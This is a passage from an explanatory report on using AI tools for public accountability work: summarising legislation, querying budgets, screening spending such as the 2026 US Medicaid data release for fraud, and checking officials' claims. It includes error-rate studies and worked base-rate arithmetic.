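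*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers summaries of legislative transcripts. A model judge rates each summary for coverage, factual alignment, coherence and political neutrality, and the researchers leave ratings by human experts to future work. The neutrality ratings therefore depend on one model's standard, and a judge that shares a summary's political bias may not detect it.

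Models seem to differ a lot in political neutrality. Chen and colleagues compared ten large models in a separate test of it, and the scores ranged from 31 to 97. Thomson Reuters' own model scored highest, but the company ran the test itself. The scores varied far more than those for legal summaries, so a group that picks a tool by its summarising score could end up with a strongly slanted one.

### Council meetings and policy documents

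For CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, worked with a team of academics and journalists to test AI summaries of local government meetings. They gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro transcripts and minutes from Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York, and asked for summaries of about 200 and about 500 words. They ran every prompt five times in each tool, because the same prompt can produce different answers, and compared the results with human-written summaries.

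The short summaries from every tool except Gemini were better than the human ones, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. Detailed instructions about what to include didn't help, and the plain request for "a short summary of this document" gave the most accurate results.

The long summaries were much worse. They contained only about half the facts in the human versions and more hallucinations than the short ones. The human summaries took three to four hours each, compared with about a minute for the AI ones.

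The best tool, ChatGPT-4o, consistently got less than 1% of its facts wrong. A resident who checked every sentence of one of its long summaries would find almost nothing to correct, but could still have missed half of what mattered at the meeting. The comparison may be a little harsh, because a tool would lose points for picking different facts from the ones a human chose, even if they were equally important. The results are also for 2025 models. A group could repeat the test on its own council's meetings in a few days, and the results would be more useful to it than a general ranking of tools.

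*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested how AI tools answer questions about documents rather than how they summarise them. The researchers collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, almost all of them news articles and legal documents. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. Each tool answered the questions using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT couldn't take more than 100. One researcher checked the resulting 40 answers sentence by sentence.

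Twelve of the 40 answers, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The tools rarely got names or numbers wrong. More often they described a document in ways its text didn't support, such as claiming that an article was meant for a general audience. They also presented opinions as facts, such as a senator's view, expressed at a hearing, that TikTok was dangerous.

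Omitting who made a claim can be a serious error in an audit. Shortening "a losing bidder told the council that the contractor overcharged the town" to "the contractor overcharged the town" presents an allegation as fact and gives the reader no reason to ask about the bidder's motives. This is a lost qualifier in the classification above. Hagar and colleagues point out that such errors are harder to spot than a wrong date because they sound plausible. They recommend that journalists check who made each claim as carefully as they check names and figures.

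About 14% of the errors were more alarming. For example, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an explanation that the document it cited didn't mention.

### From one claim to a whole summary

A tool can be very reliable on each claim and still produce many flawed summaries. If a summary makes 20 claims, each has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole summary is right is

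0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82%. A group that summarised 500 bills in this way would publish about 90 summaries with at least one error. At 95% reliability per claim, only 36% of summaries would be fully correct. To get 95% of summaries fully correct, each claim would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

The independence assumption is doubtful, though, because errors tend to come in groups. In Hagar and colleagues' study, Gemini's faulty answers contained four errors on average, NotebookLM's three and ChatGPT's 1.5. If a model misunderstands "public works contract" in a bill, for example, it will probably get both the bidding rules and the publication rules wrong.

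Errors affect far fewer summaries when they are grouped together. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 summaries with 20 claims each, and 1% of the 20,000 claims, or 200, are wrong. If the errors are independent, they will affect about 182 summaries. If they always occur four to a summary, they will affect only 50, and 95% of the summaries will be fully correct. The 82% figure is therefore probably too low for a tool that is right about 99% of claims.

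But the 50 bad summaries would be worse, with four errors each, and long, complicated bills would probably be over-represented among them. Those are often the bills that people most need help with. Someone who finds one error in a summary should distrust the rest of it, especially the claims that depend on the same definition. Running the same tool twice is a weak check, because a misunderstanding that affected four claims may well recur the second time.

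### What reduces the errors

The simplest remedy is to make the tool quote or cite a passage for every claim. The best evidence for this in the studies above is NotebookLM's 13% error rate, against 40% for the other two tools, but it's weak. NotebookLM gave only 15 answers, and if all three tools were equally good, a difference at least this unusual would turn up by chance about one time in seven. The tools also ran on different models and handled documents in different ways, so the citations may not have been the cause. And NotebookLM made the same kinds of mistakes as the others, only less often. Karp and colleagues mention an earlier study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, all of which retrieve real documents.

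Citing source passages makes errors quicker to spot, but it does little to reveal omissions, since a tool can't cite a passage for something it left out.

Comparing the old law with the new one deals with omissions more directly. For the public works bill, ordinary software could make the replacements in the Act and list every section that uses the term "public works contract". The model would then have section 30 as input when it explained the emergency exemption, and a resident could look at the same list. None of the tests above measured how much this helps, but it probably would help, because the chatbots that Mendoza and colleagues tested rarely made mistakes once they had the right data. But following a definition through a statute is harder than reading off a number, and the method fails if the published version of the Act is out of date.

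A second model can also check the first one's summaries. The FaithJudge results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose 30 of 1,000 summaries contain an unsupported claim, and the checker catches 81% of the bad summaries and wrongly flags 13% of the good ones, as FaithJudge did on its hard cases. It will flag about 24 of the 30 bad summaries and 129 of the 970 good ones. A person who rereads those 153 summaries, about 15% of the total, will find the 24 bad ones. Only 6 bad summaries will remain among the other 847, an error rate of 0.7% instead of 3%.

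That works well for a group with a volunteer to read the flagged summaries. It works much less well for a group that deletes or rewrites everything the checker flags, because five out of six flagged summaries were fine. The figures in practice could be better or worse. An ordinary checker won't have FaithJudge's human notes to guide it, but most summaries are easier to judge than the ones in that test.

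Adding more checkers may not help. When Tamber and colleagues combined the votes of three or four checkers, balanced accuracy was 80% to 81%, lower than the best checker achieved alone. Asking a model to correct its own summary doesn't seem to be enough either. When Liu and colleagues tried it, human summaries were still more informative and more faithful. A checker that only compares claims with the source will pass a summary that omits emergency repairs. To catch the omission, it needs a list of what the summary should contain, such as every section of the Act that the bill would affect.

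## Answering budget questions and screening public spending

A mistake in an answer about a budget is easier to prove than one in a summary of a bill, but not necessarily easier to notice. A wrong total looks as precise as the right one, and people usually ask because they don't know what the total should be.

### Getting the right number out of a table

Suppose a city publishes this table, and a resident asks whether it spent more on road repair last year than the year before.

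| Road repair ($ thousands) | Adopted budget | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | 1,200 | 1,310 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,350 | 1,240 |

Spending fell by $70,000, or about 5%. A tool that reads the adopted budget instead will report a rise of $150,000, or 12.5%. Both columns are genuine, so a link to the table would seem to support either answer. They normally differ because a council adopts its budget before the year starts and then deals with floods, vacant posts and late grants.

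The words "$ thousands" appear only once, and in a long document they may be several pages away from the figures. If a tool loses them, it will report that the city spent $1,240 on its roads, which most people would question. People are less likely to catch the mistake if the tool adds figures from two documents, one in thousands and one in full dollars.

Fiscal years cause false alarms too. If the city's fiscal year 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025, a bill the city paid in August 2024 belongs to fiscal year 2025. Someone who compares the table with a list of payments for the calendar year will find a discrepancy caused only by the different dates.

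Scanned tables add further risk because software has to work out which row and column each figure belongs to. If it skips an empty cell, the figures after it can shift left into the wrong columns. It can also read a footnote mark as a digit, so that 310 with a footnote 2 becomes 3,102. Accountants often put negative amounts in brackets, and if the software drops the brackets, a refund is recorded as a payment.

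The easiest defence is to check the extracted figures against totals printed in the document. In the road contract example, misreading a blurred $80,000 as $50,000 hid the whole overrun. If the ledger also prints its total of $460,000, the software can add up the five payments it extracted, get $430,000 and warn the user. This check won't catch an error when the figures still add up to the printed total, such as reading the right table for the wrong year.

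### Budget chatbots in the Philippines and Nigeria

*I created an AI chatbot to speak to my country’s budget* (Tordecilla, 2024) gives an unusually detailed account of what can go wrong. The Philippine government publishes its budget as a spreadsheet, so it didn't need scanning, but the approved budget for 2024 had nearly 700,000 items in 18 columns. Tordecilla, a journalist, loaded the spreadsheet into a customised version of ChatGPT called the Budget Bot. A user asks a question in plain English, and the model writes a short Python program that searches the spreadsheet.

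The bot ran out of time whenever it tried to open the budget spreadsheet, until Tordecilla converted it to a simpler format. Then the bot searched for the wrong names. It correctly expanded "UP" to "University of the Philippines", but the budget lists the "University of the Philippines System". Tordecilla gave it a list of official names and told it not to guess. The bot often failed to use the list until Tordecilla changed the file type, and it didn't use longer lists at all.

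The columns were a harder problem because each agency fills out its own form, so the name of a road project is in one column and the name of a school is in another. The government provides no guide to the columns, and Tordecilla worked them out through trial and error. Splitting the budget into several linked tables led to frequent errors and garbage results, so Tordecilla went back to a single table. The bot also needed extra entries for agencies that had changed their names, and instructions on handling blank cells and amounts in thousands of pesos.

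The time-outs and ignored files were limitations of 2024 software, and current models probably handle them much better. But even a very capable model has to work out what each column means in a particular country's budget, and it may get this wrong without producing an error message.

The bot's detailed files covered the approved budgets for 2023 and 2024 and the proposed budget for 2025. Tordecilla told it to assume 2025 if the user didn't give a year, so someone who asked how much the health department gets would have received a figure that Congress hadn't yet approved. Comparing that figure with the 2024 budget could suggest a cut or an increase that never happened.

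An approved budget still isn't a record of spending. Tordecilla suggested that reporters could use the bot to find out which flood-control projects the government had funded. The next year, a scandal broke out over such projects. Eva, a reporter for the newspaper BusinessWorld, writes that, according to congressional hearings, irregular projects may have drained billions of pesos from public funds. A reporter can use the budget to find out where a flood wall should be, but someone has to visit the site to check whether it is there, as with the gravel in Olken's Indonesian villages.

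BudgIT, a Nigerian civic group, started with much worse records. Iseniyi's *How AI Is Rewriting the Story of Public Accountability in Nigeria* describes budgets in unsearchable PDFs of hundreds of pages, with inconsistent templates and conflicting numbers. The group's analysts copied out and cleaned the figures by hand, which often took weeks, and a detailed answer to one citizen could take a day. BudgIT's AI assistant, BIMI, now answers in seconds.

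BIMI relies on a decade of that manual work, including the anomalies staff had documented, so a new group with only the PDFs shouldn't expect the same results. Iseniyi says BIMI's answers are accurate but gives no error rate, and BudgIT is describing its own product. One of the example questions is "How much did my state allocate to primary healthcare this year?" A correct answer wouldn't show how much of the money reached a clinic. When two official documents conflict, a tool should show both figures, because choosing one silently would hide a discrepancy that a citizen might want to ask about.

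### Letting code do the sums

A language model that answers directly estimates a total in the same way as any other text. This may work for five payments, but it is a poor way to add up thousands of budget lines. A program adds exactly, and it gives the same total each time someone runs it on the same data. For the road repair table, the model might write:

```
rows = budget[(budget.department == "Roads") & (budget.year == 2025)]
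total = rows.actual.sum() * 1000
```

These two lines show which department, year and column the tool used, and that it converted thousands into dollars. If the model had written "adopted" instead of "actual", someone who knows the budget could spot the mistake, change one word and run the program again. If the tool gave only the answer, "$1.24 million", they couldn't see which column it had used or correct it.

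Code can still be wrong. If the city records some of its road spending under "Bridges and Roads", this program will leave it out, and the total will look reasonable. It would help if the tool also reported how many rows it matched and let the user open them.

ChatGPT users can see the Budget Bot's code, but most people can't read Python, so Tordecilla also told the bot to explain in words which files it was searching and what it was looking for. The explanation makes the search much easier to follow, but the model writes it, and it could describe a slightly different search from the one the code ran. A watchdog group that publishes figures from such a tool should have at least one person who can read the code.

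### Why most flags can be wrong

When a tool screens payments for problems that nobody has reported, even a low error rate can produce a list that is mostly wrong. Take 10,000 payments, of which 100 are bad. Suppose a tool has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of the good payments. Then

true flags = 100 × 90% = 90

false flags = 9,900 × 5% = 495

precision = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

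This is an application of Bayes' rule, which shows how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of something. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When there are 99 good payments for every bad one and a tool catches 90% of the bad ones with a 5% false-alarm rate, only about 15% of its flags are correct. Out of 10,000 payments, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of good payments that get flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong.

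The false-alarm rate has a huge effect on what an auditor can do with the list. Suppose the auditor has time to check 50 flags, chosen at random:

| False-alarm rate | Flags | Precision | Real cases found in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 585 | 15% | about 8 |
| 0.5% | about 140 | 65% | about 32 |

Better recall would help much less. Even if the tool caught every bad payment, a 5% false-alarm rate would keep precision at about 17%.

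In practice, a stricter setting usually misses more real cases. Suppose that cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% also reduced recall to 50%. The tool would produce about 100 flags, half of them correct, and 50 checks would find 25 real cases, still about three times as many as with the looser setting. But an auditor who had time to check all 585 flags would do better with the looser setting, because it would uncover 90 cases instead of 50.

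A group can also improve precision by choosing where to look. If it screens only contracts that a town awarded without competing bids, and 10% of those have a problem, about 67% of the original tool's flags would be correct, even with its 5% false-alarm rate. Cutting that rate to 0.5% without narrowing the search would improve precision by about as much. But if only one payment in 1,000 is bad, fewer than 2% of the original tool's flags will be correct, well below the 10% threshold at which the auditor in the earlier example would stop reading.

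A second test helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose the group applies another test with the same error rates to the 585 flags. It would keep 81 of the 90 real problems but only about 25 of the 495 false alarms, raising precision to 77%. If the second test responds to the same harmless feature as the first, precision may hardly improve. For example, a clinic that gives an expensive drug will look unusual in both its cost per visit and its cost per patient.

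### Brazil's Serenata de Amor

The well-known Brazilian civic screening project Serenata de Amor began in 2016, long before current chatbots. A data scientist, a sociologist and an entrepreneur raised money from the public to examine the expenses of members of Congress. They named the project after a Brazilian sweet, a reference to Sweden's "Toblerone affair", in which a politician used an official credit card to buy groceries.

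The main target was an allowance that deputies in the lower house can spend on their parliamentary work. The limit depends on a deputy's home state, and the maximum was about R$45,000 (US$13,000) a month, according to *Correspondence Analysis of Government Expenditure Patterns* (2018). Deputies pay first and then claim the money back. HackerNoon's *How an Artificial Intelligence Project Is Helping to Make Brazilian Politicians More Accountable* reports that four administrators together handled an average of 1,500 claims a day. If each worked eight hours without a break, they would have about 77 seconds per claim.

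Open Knowledge Brasil's project documentation, *Serenata de Amor*, describes two programs. Rosie reads the expense data and produces a file of suspicious claims using machine-learning classifiers, which learn from examples how to sort items into categories. Jarbas displays those claims on a website, where people can browse them and judge whether each suspicion is valid. For example, a classifier for meals might flag a lunch that cost far more than usual for the same restaurant, and a volunteer could then check whether the deputy had paid for a table of guests.

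This division of work treats Rosie's output as leads to check, which is sensible because few claims are likely to be improper. If 1% of the 1,500 daily claims were improper, a tool with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 flags a day, of which only 13 or 14 would be correct. Four administrators with 77 seconds per claim couldn't investigate that many flags, but several hundred volunteers might.

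The volunteers still needed the Chamber to act on their complaints, which was harder because the sums were small. Investigating an improper lunch claim could easily cost more than the deputy would repay. A better reason to investigate is that other deputies may become more careful. The share of complaints that led to repayment would therefore be a better measure of Rosie's value than the number of claims it flagged.

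The project later expanded to the Senate, and its code is still open for other groups to run or adapt. A group adapting it for another parliament would have to rebuild much of the knowledge behind it, since expense rules and normal lunch prices will be different there.

### The Medicaid release

The largest recent attempt to recruit the public as auditors was in the United States. On 13 February 2026, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) team at the US health department (HHS) published a file of payments from 2018 to 2024 under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States run Medicaid, and the federal government pays much of the cost. The file had more than 227 million rows and covered roughly 1.8 million provider identity numbers.

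Each row lists the provider that billed for a service, the provider that delivered it, a procedure code, the month, the number of patients, the number of claims and the total Medicaid paid. Elon Musk, who had previously led DOGE, wrote that "the level of fraud is easy to identify", according to Axios' *Musk declares victory with Medicaid data release*. DOGE said the file would have made it easy to detect a large autism fraud in Minnesota.

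The base rate alone makes this promise doubtful. Suppose 1% of the 1.8 million providers are fraudulent, and a screening tool is as good as the one above, with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It would correctly flag 16,200 providers and wrongly flag 89,100. The Justice Department has 75 experienced prosecutors for the most complex health-care fraud, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Citizen Sleuths Spotlight Red Flags Galore in Government Spending* (2026). That is about 1,400 flags per prosecutor. State investigators would share the work, but the list would still be far too long to investigate.

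The people who searched the file were often more careful than those who publicized its launch. One independent writer mapped providers, rated each one's priority from low to critical, and called this "a form of triage". Reporters from RealClearInvestigations used the map to visit half a dozen addresses in New Orleans and found only two of the providers open. They concluded that neither their visits nor the online analyses gave clear evidence of anything illegal.

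Some of the large totals look less strange when compared with the number of patients served. One of the New Orleans home-care agencies had received $11 million over seven years, and a worker there said it usually had about 70 patients. A home visit costs $150 to $200, according to the article. Two visits a week to each patient at $200 would come to about $10.2 million over the seven years. An honest agency of that size would therefore be expected to receive roughly $11 million, though this doesn't prove that the agency made the visits.

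### What the file left out

KFF's *What Newly Released Medicaid Data Do and Don't Tell Us* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research group, explains why comparisons within the file can mislead. The file excludes prescription drugs and all institutional records, and it lacks diagnoses, Medicaid enrollment figures and details such as whether a patient saw a doctor in person. An analyst can see that payments for a service doubled, but not whether the number of people entitled to it also doubled.

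Procedure codes also vary widely in how much care they cover. Psychotherapy has separate codes for sessions of 30, 45 and 60 minutes, but one code for personal care covers anything from 15 minutes to a whole day. As a result, an official example of how to use the data made personal care look like Medicaid's largest expense. Guyer, Herring and Nolan, in *Before You Cry 'Fraud'*, put its real share at about 2.5% of Medicaid spending in 2023. Hospital care, which the file mostly leaves out, is by far the largest category. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, adds that the same code can cover 15 minutes in one state and 24 hours in another.

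The word "provider" can also mislead, because it can mean one therapist, a large clinic or a county health department. KFF found that 10 of the 20 largest "providers" in the official example were state or local government agencies, which both deliver care and pay others to deliver it. A screen that ranks providers only by income will put many of these agencies near the top.

Central billing has the same effect. Jennica Pounds, who analyses government spending on X, pointed out that nearly $4 billion in claims had gone to a Brooklyn postcode with just over 30,000 residents. New York officials didn't dispute the number, but explained that some companies handle payments centrally and then distribute the money to many others. Pounds told RealClearInvestigations that the New York data didn't contain signs of fraud "in and of itself". The total was right, but comparing it with the number of local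 residents made no sense. Governments also make serious mistakes with such figures. *Trump administration admits a glaring error* (Swenson, 2026) describes one in a federal fraud probe into New York's Medicaid programme.

Some of the data were unreliable to begin with. According to KFF, the federal Medicaid agency (CMS) had rated six states' 2024 data on total spending for these services as unusable, and another 16 states' as of high concern. KFF couldn't tell whether the public file included those data. Davis and Livshen (2026), in *Over easy or undercooked?*, found that total payments dropped sharply in November and December 2024, probably because states hadn't finished reporting.

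Davis and Livshen also compared Utah with Alaska for 2023. Utah's providers received $704 million for about 452,000 people on Medicaid, or roughly $1,560 per person. Alaska's received $965 million for about 256,000 people, or roughly $3,760 per person. Missing data may explain part of the gap, because private managed-care plans cover 77% of Utah's patients and none of Alaska's, and the file may not include all of the plans' payments. Differences in the rates that states pay could also explain some of it. Someone who saw only the per-person figures could easily accuse Alaska's doctors of overcharging.

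Ordinary payment arrangements can also distort the figures for a single provider. *HHS’s Medicaid provider spending data* (2026), a paper by the actuarial firm Milliman, describes insurers that pay a clinic a fixed sum for a range of services. The clinic may record the entire sum under one code and bill almost nothing for everything else, which makes one service look far too expensive and the others almost free. Milliman concludes that the file works best as a "screening layer" and that analyses based on it alone may produce too many false positives.

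### Withdrawal and return

The file was offline by 4 March, less than three weeks after its release. HHS said it was "temporarily unavailable while we make improvements" but didn't say what was wrong with it, according to HFMA's *DOGE releases (then removes) Medicaid billing data to expand fraud oversight (updated)* (2026). A copy on a platform for sharing AI models and data also disappeared that month, but other copies remained widely available. Milliman noted on 2 April that the official site was still down.

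The withdrawal made accountability harder. Anyone who had published an accusation in February could no longer link to the official record, and an accused provider could no longer easily check the accusation against it. Unofficial copies helped, but a reader would have to trust that nobody had changed them.

The file was soon available again. CMS's *Notice of Public Data Asset Release* (2026), filed on 2 April, lists Medicaid spending by provider and service among the data the agency has made available. CMS says in the notice that it has removed identifying information and limited the data to protect patients, but it doesn't explain the earlier withdrawal. The catalogue on HHS's *Open Data Platform* shows only one version of the file, dated 9 February, so users can't tell from it what improvements, if any, were made.

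In July, CMS announced two more files, one on drug spending and the other on which providers were enrolled in Medicaid and when. The enrolment file includes the type of provider, which might help analysts separate county health departments from private clinics, but it does not show how many patients were enrolled. According to Learn Laws' *CMS Unveils New Medicaid Data Assets to Enhance Transparency and Combat Fraud* (2026), the agency warned users to exclude placeholder codes and said that some payment amounts may come from claims that Medicaid had denied. Such warnings are useful, and AcademyHealth, an organisation of health researchers, had complained that the February file came without a user guide.

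### The case for openness

The release still had benefits. In *Pervasive Medicaid Fraud*, Blase argues that states have little reason to police Medicaid payments because the federal government covers about 70% of the cost, with no cap. Blase, who runs the Paragon Health Institute and advised President Trump in his first term, thinks open data will let independent auditors find sudden increases in billing. It should also deter fraud by making detection more likely.

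A crude screen would probably have caught some of Blase's examples. In Indiana, Medicaid spending on a common autism therapy reportedly rose from $21 million in 2017 to $611 million in 2023. A federal audit then found that 95 of 100 sampled months of patients' treatment lacked required documentation. The 29-fold increase was a strong reason to investigate, although missing paperwork doesn't prove fraud and billing can grow for innocent reasons, as Davis and Livshen rightly point out.

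Access used to be difficult even for experts. Milliman reports that researchers who want the detailed records wait about two to four months and typically pay $15,000 to $22,000 a year per user. Guyer and colleagues strongly criticise the claims about fraud but say the release should have been unequivocally good news. Previously, researchers could not see what managed-care plans paid providers, even with special permission. So there is more agreement about publishing the data than the public argument suggests. Critics mainly object to the claim that outsiders can identify fraud from this file alone.

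A public file of flagged spending could plausibly deter fraud, since audits reduced corruption in Indonesia and Brazil. But officials there expected a professional auditor who could examine the road or the contracts. People running a fraudulent clinic have less to fear from a public file if they expect the clinic's flag to be overlooked among thousands of false ones.

US law lets a private person go further by suing over false claims against the government and keeping part of any money recovered, as Health Law Advisor's *DOGE’s Attempt to Crowdsource Medicaid Fraud Scrutiny* explains. This rewards people for building a case, though it may also attract people who hope for a settlement. A case would need much more evidence than an unusual total, and Fox News reports that prosecutors and privacy experts expect patient privacy, standards of proof and uneven state data to be obstacles.

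### An AI agent's top ten

DoltHub, which makes a database that keeps a full history of changes, used the Medicaid file to demonstrate an AI agent based on Claude. The agent scored providers on five signs of possible fraud, ranked them, and searched the web for information about the top ten. DoltHub says the analysis took about five hours. The company ran the demonstration itself and didn't compare the results with known fraud cases, so we can't determine the tool's precision or recall from it.

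The five signs were:

- more than $15,000 per claim;
- more than $27,156 per patient;
- more than $10 million through three or fewer procedure codes;
- more than 139 claims per patient;
- more than 500 providers delivering the services, with over $1 million in payments.

The agent itself classified four of the top ten as likely or clear false positives. Two were haemophilia programmes, whose drugs are among the most expensive in medicine. The other two were a county psychiatric hospital and a non-profit that provides residential treatment. The agent rated the remaining six from "borderline" to "highly suspicious", but it didn't confirm fraud in any of their flagged payments. The precision for these ten could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

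The dismissals were the most useful part of the exercise. The agent clearly explained why a haemophilia centre receives so much money per patient, which a reporter might need an afternoon to learn. A language model that looks for innocent explanations could remove many false alarms before a person sees the list, although it might also accept a convenient excuse from a provider's website.

The scoring was much weaker. All ten providers met the test for few procedure codes, nine exceeded the per-patient limit, and none met either of the last two tests. A specialist clinic with one costly treatment will naturally have few codes, a high cost per claim and a high cost per patient. Because these three signs tend to occur together, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so the ranking was partly a list of expensive specialists.

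Some of the web searches raised suspicion without adding much evidence. For one provider, the agent gave weight to an old settlement over a different drug. For another, it noted that the provider's office was in the same building as a company under press scrutiny, though it said this didn't show wrongdoing. Past fraud can be a fair reason to check a provider sooner, but it doesn't make a particular payment improper. DoltHub nevertheless published the providers' names beside the agent's verdicts and concluded that Claude can find fraud. This evidence shows only that the agent found some leads, and publishing them with names risked harming people who had done nothing wrong.

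The most serious error involved payment per claim. Imagine two care homes that each charge $300 a day to look after a resident for 30 days. The first sends Medicaid a claim every day, and the second sends one claim at the end of the month. Then

first home: $9,000 / 30 claims = $300 per claim

second home: $9,000 / 1 claim = $9,000 per claim

The homes provide the same care at the same price, but the second seems to charge 30 times as much. Davis and Livshen warned about this in February. The Medicaid file doesn't include dates of service or the number of days, so an analyst can't tell from it how much care a claim covers.

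The agent compared such claims with daily rates anyway. It called one group-home company "highly suspicious" partly because it had received about $11,600 per claim for a service with published base rates of $23 to $288 a day. That comparison makes the company look at least 40 times too expensive. The agent mentioned claims covering several days as a possible explanation but still recommended a serious investigation.

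Its own figures allow a rough correction. The agent counted about 3,200 patients over 65 months, but the file counts patients separately each month, so that total includes a resident who stays for a year 12 times. Milliman warns about such double counting. The company probably had about 50 residents at a time, with about 2.5 claims per resident each month. If they stayed all month, a typical claim covered about 12 days, and the payment came to a little under $1,000 a day.

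That is a bit more than three times the highest base rate, compared with 40 times before the correction. The figure may still deserve a question, because the company might be overcharging. But the company might also look after people who need several staff around the clock, and a state could reasonably pay more than its base rate for that care. The file doesn't show which explanation is right, so the agent should have said that it couldn't calculate a daily price and asked for the number of days billed.

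## Checking what officials say

Unlike a screening tool, which looks for problems in a given set of payments, a claim check starts with a statement an official chose to make, often based on figures outsiders haven't seen. The checker has to work out which records could test it.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a mayor says, "We've raised school funding every year since 2022, because this town puts its children first." A careful check has five steps:

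1. Find a checkable claim.
2. Fix its meaning.
3. Find evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker.
4. Compare the claim with the evidence.
5. Give a verdict, or abstain.

Sometimes only part of an official's statement can be checked. If a mayor says the town puts its children first, for example, no record can show whether that is true. AI tools can mistake opinions and jokes for factual claims. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI system that wrote corrections to posts on the social network X. When raters criticised a correction, they called it unnecessary 37% of the time if the AI had written it and 26% if a person had. The system had often taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally.

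"Raised funding" also needs a definition. If the town spent $50 million in 2022 and $51 million in 2023, while prices rose by 4%, then in 2022 dollars it spent

$51 million / 1.04 ≈ $49 million

A mayor's claim that school spending has risen can be true in cash terms but false after inflation, and spending per pupil could give yet another answer. A tool that picks one definition without saying so can make the mayor look honest or dishonest, so it should report the result for each reasonable definition.

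Independent evidence can be scarcer than it looks. If a mayor's press office publishes a figure and six websites repeat it, a web search will find seven pages but only one source. A town's audited accounts are better evidence, because someone outside the mayor's office has checked them.

The comparison has to cover every year, because a tool that looks only at 2022 and 2025 could miss a cut in 2024. If one year's accounts are missing, a fall in any other year would still show that the claim is false, but the claim would be unproven if funding rose in all the years with accounts. In that case, the tool should list the years it could confirm and abstain on the claim as a whole.

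### Five million people in New York

In March 2026 Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal Medicaid agency (CMS), announced a fraud investigation into New York's Medicaid programme. In a video and a letter to the governor, Oz claimed that the programme had provided personal care, such as help with bathing and meals, to about 5 million people in the previous year. The true number was about 450,000, according to *'It's really slapdash'*, an Associated Press report (Swenson, 2026). A CMS spokesman, Chris Krepich, told the AP in April that CMS had misidentified how New York applies billing codes and had since refined its method.

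New York's Medicaid programme has 6.8 million members, so the two figures imply very different shares:

5,000,000 / 6,800,000 ≈ 74%

450,000 / 6,800,000 ≈ 7%

Oz had called the rate "unheard of", but treated it as a sign that something was wrong in New York. An implausible number is a good lead, but it can just as easily mean that somebody has misread the data.

Evidence from outside the agency, the third step above, exposed the error. Michael Kinnucan, a health policy adviser at the Fiscal Policy Institute who knows the state's programme well, published an analysis that drew attention to the claim, and CMS then admitted the mistake to the Associated Press. Kinnucan said a phone call could have cleared it up.

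An AI tool with only Oz's statement and the agency's data would probably have confirmed the claim. If it had read the codes as CMS did, it would have counted the same 5 million people. It could have linked every row behind that total, and the answer would still have been 11 times too high. To do better, it would have needed:

- the number of people enrolled, which the Medicaid file that the government released in February leaves out;
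- New York's billing rules, to show what the codes cover in that state;
- a count from another source, such as the state health department;
- permission to answer that billing codes alone don't show how many people received care.

A current model might well have noticed, as Oz did, that 74% is implausibly high. But without the billing rules, it would have had little basis for deciding whether the figure reflected fraud or a misread code.

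Krepich said the investigation would continue despite the correction because CMS had other concerns, including the state's high spending per patient. A checker should give each claim a separate verdict, since one false figure doesn't refute the rest of an accusation.

### Ministers' promises in Greece

Promises are harder to check than figures, because the evidence is often a law that somebody has to interpret. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tried to automate part of this work in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*. Their software downloaded the transcripts of 233 sittings of the Greek parliament in 2025, found references to 534 different laws, and fetched the official texts of the 20 that speakers mentioned most.

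The researchers took three of these laws and picked three promises about each from ministers' speeches. A language model, Llama 3.3, then compared each promise with the law and classified it as fulfilled, deferred to a later ministerial decision, or contradicted through exceptions.

| Law | Fulfilled | Deferred | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contracts (2016) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Civil protection (2020) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
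| Labour protection (2021) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Nine promises are far too few to support Antonakaki and Ioannidis's description of the five deferrals as part of a systemic pattern. The researchers also chose the promises by hand, so a different choice could easily have reversed the result. No legal expert has reviewed the verdicts, and the paper warns that its model-based results are "exploratory indicators rather than definitive measurements".

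In a related task, the model sorted ambiguous clauses into types. Three runs gave similar results, but the model could misread a clause the same way each time. The researchers expect, for instance, that it sometimes mistakes a delayed start date for a contradiction.

The transcripts are from 2025, but the laws are four to nine years older, so a minister may have been promising to apply an existing law, which the law's text can't confirm or refute. The label "deferred" is also based only on the text. Laws often leave details to ministers, and a minister may since have issued the missing decision.

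The deferrals could still be useful leads. One article of the labour law called for a ministerial decision within six months, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis report that the decision still hadn't appeared when they did their analysis years later. A reporter could ask the ministry why. The project also has a tool that answers the public's questions about Greek laws, but it gives the model at most 4,000 characters of legal text at a time, or a page or two, so the model could easily miss an exception elsewhere in the law.

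### How often AI verdicts are right

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". It scored them by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each rating and averages the six results. A perfect score is 1. From memory alone, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and models that reason before answering did little better. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with it and rarely cited anything.

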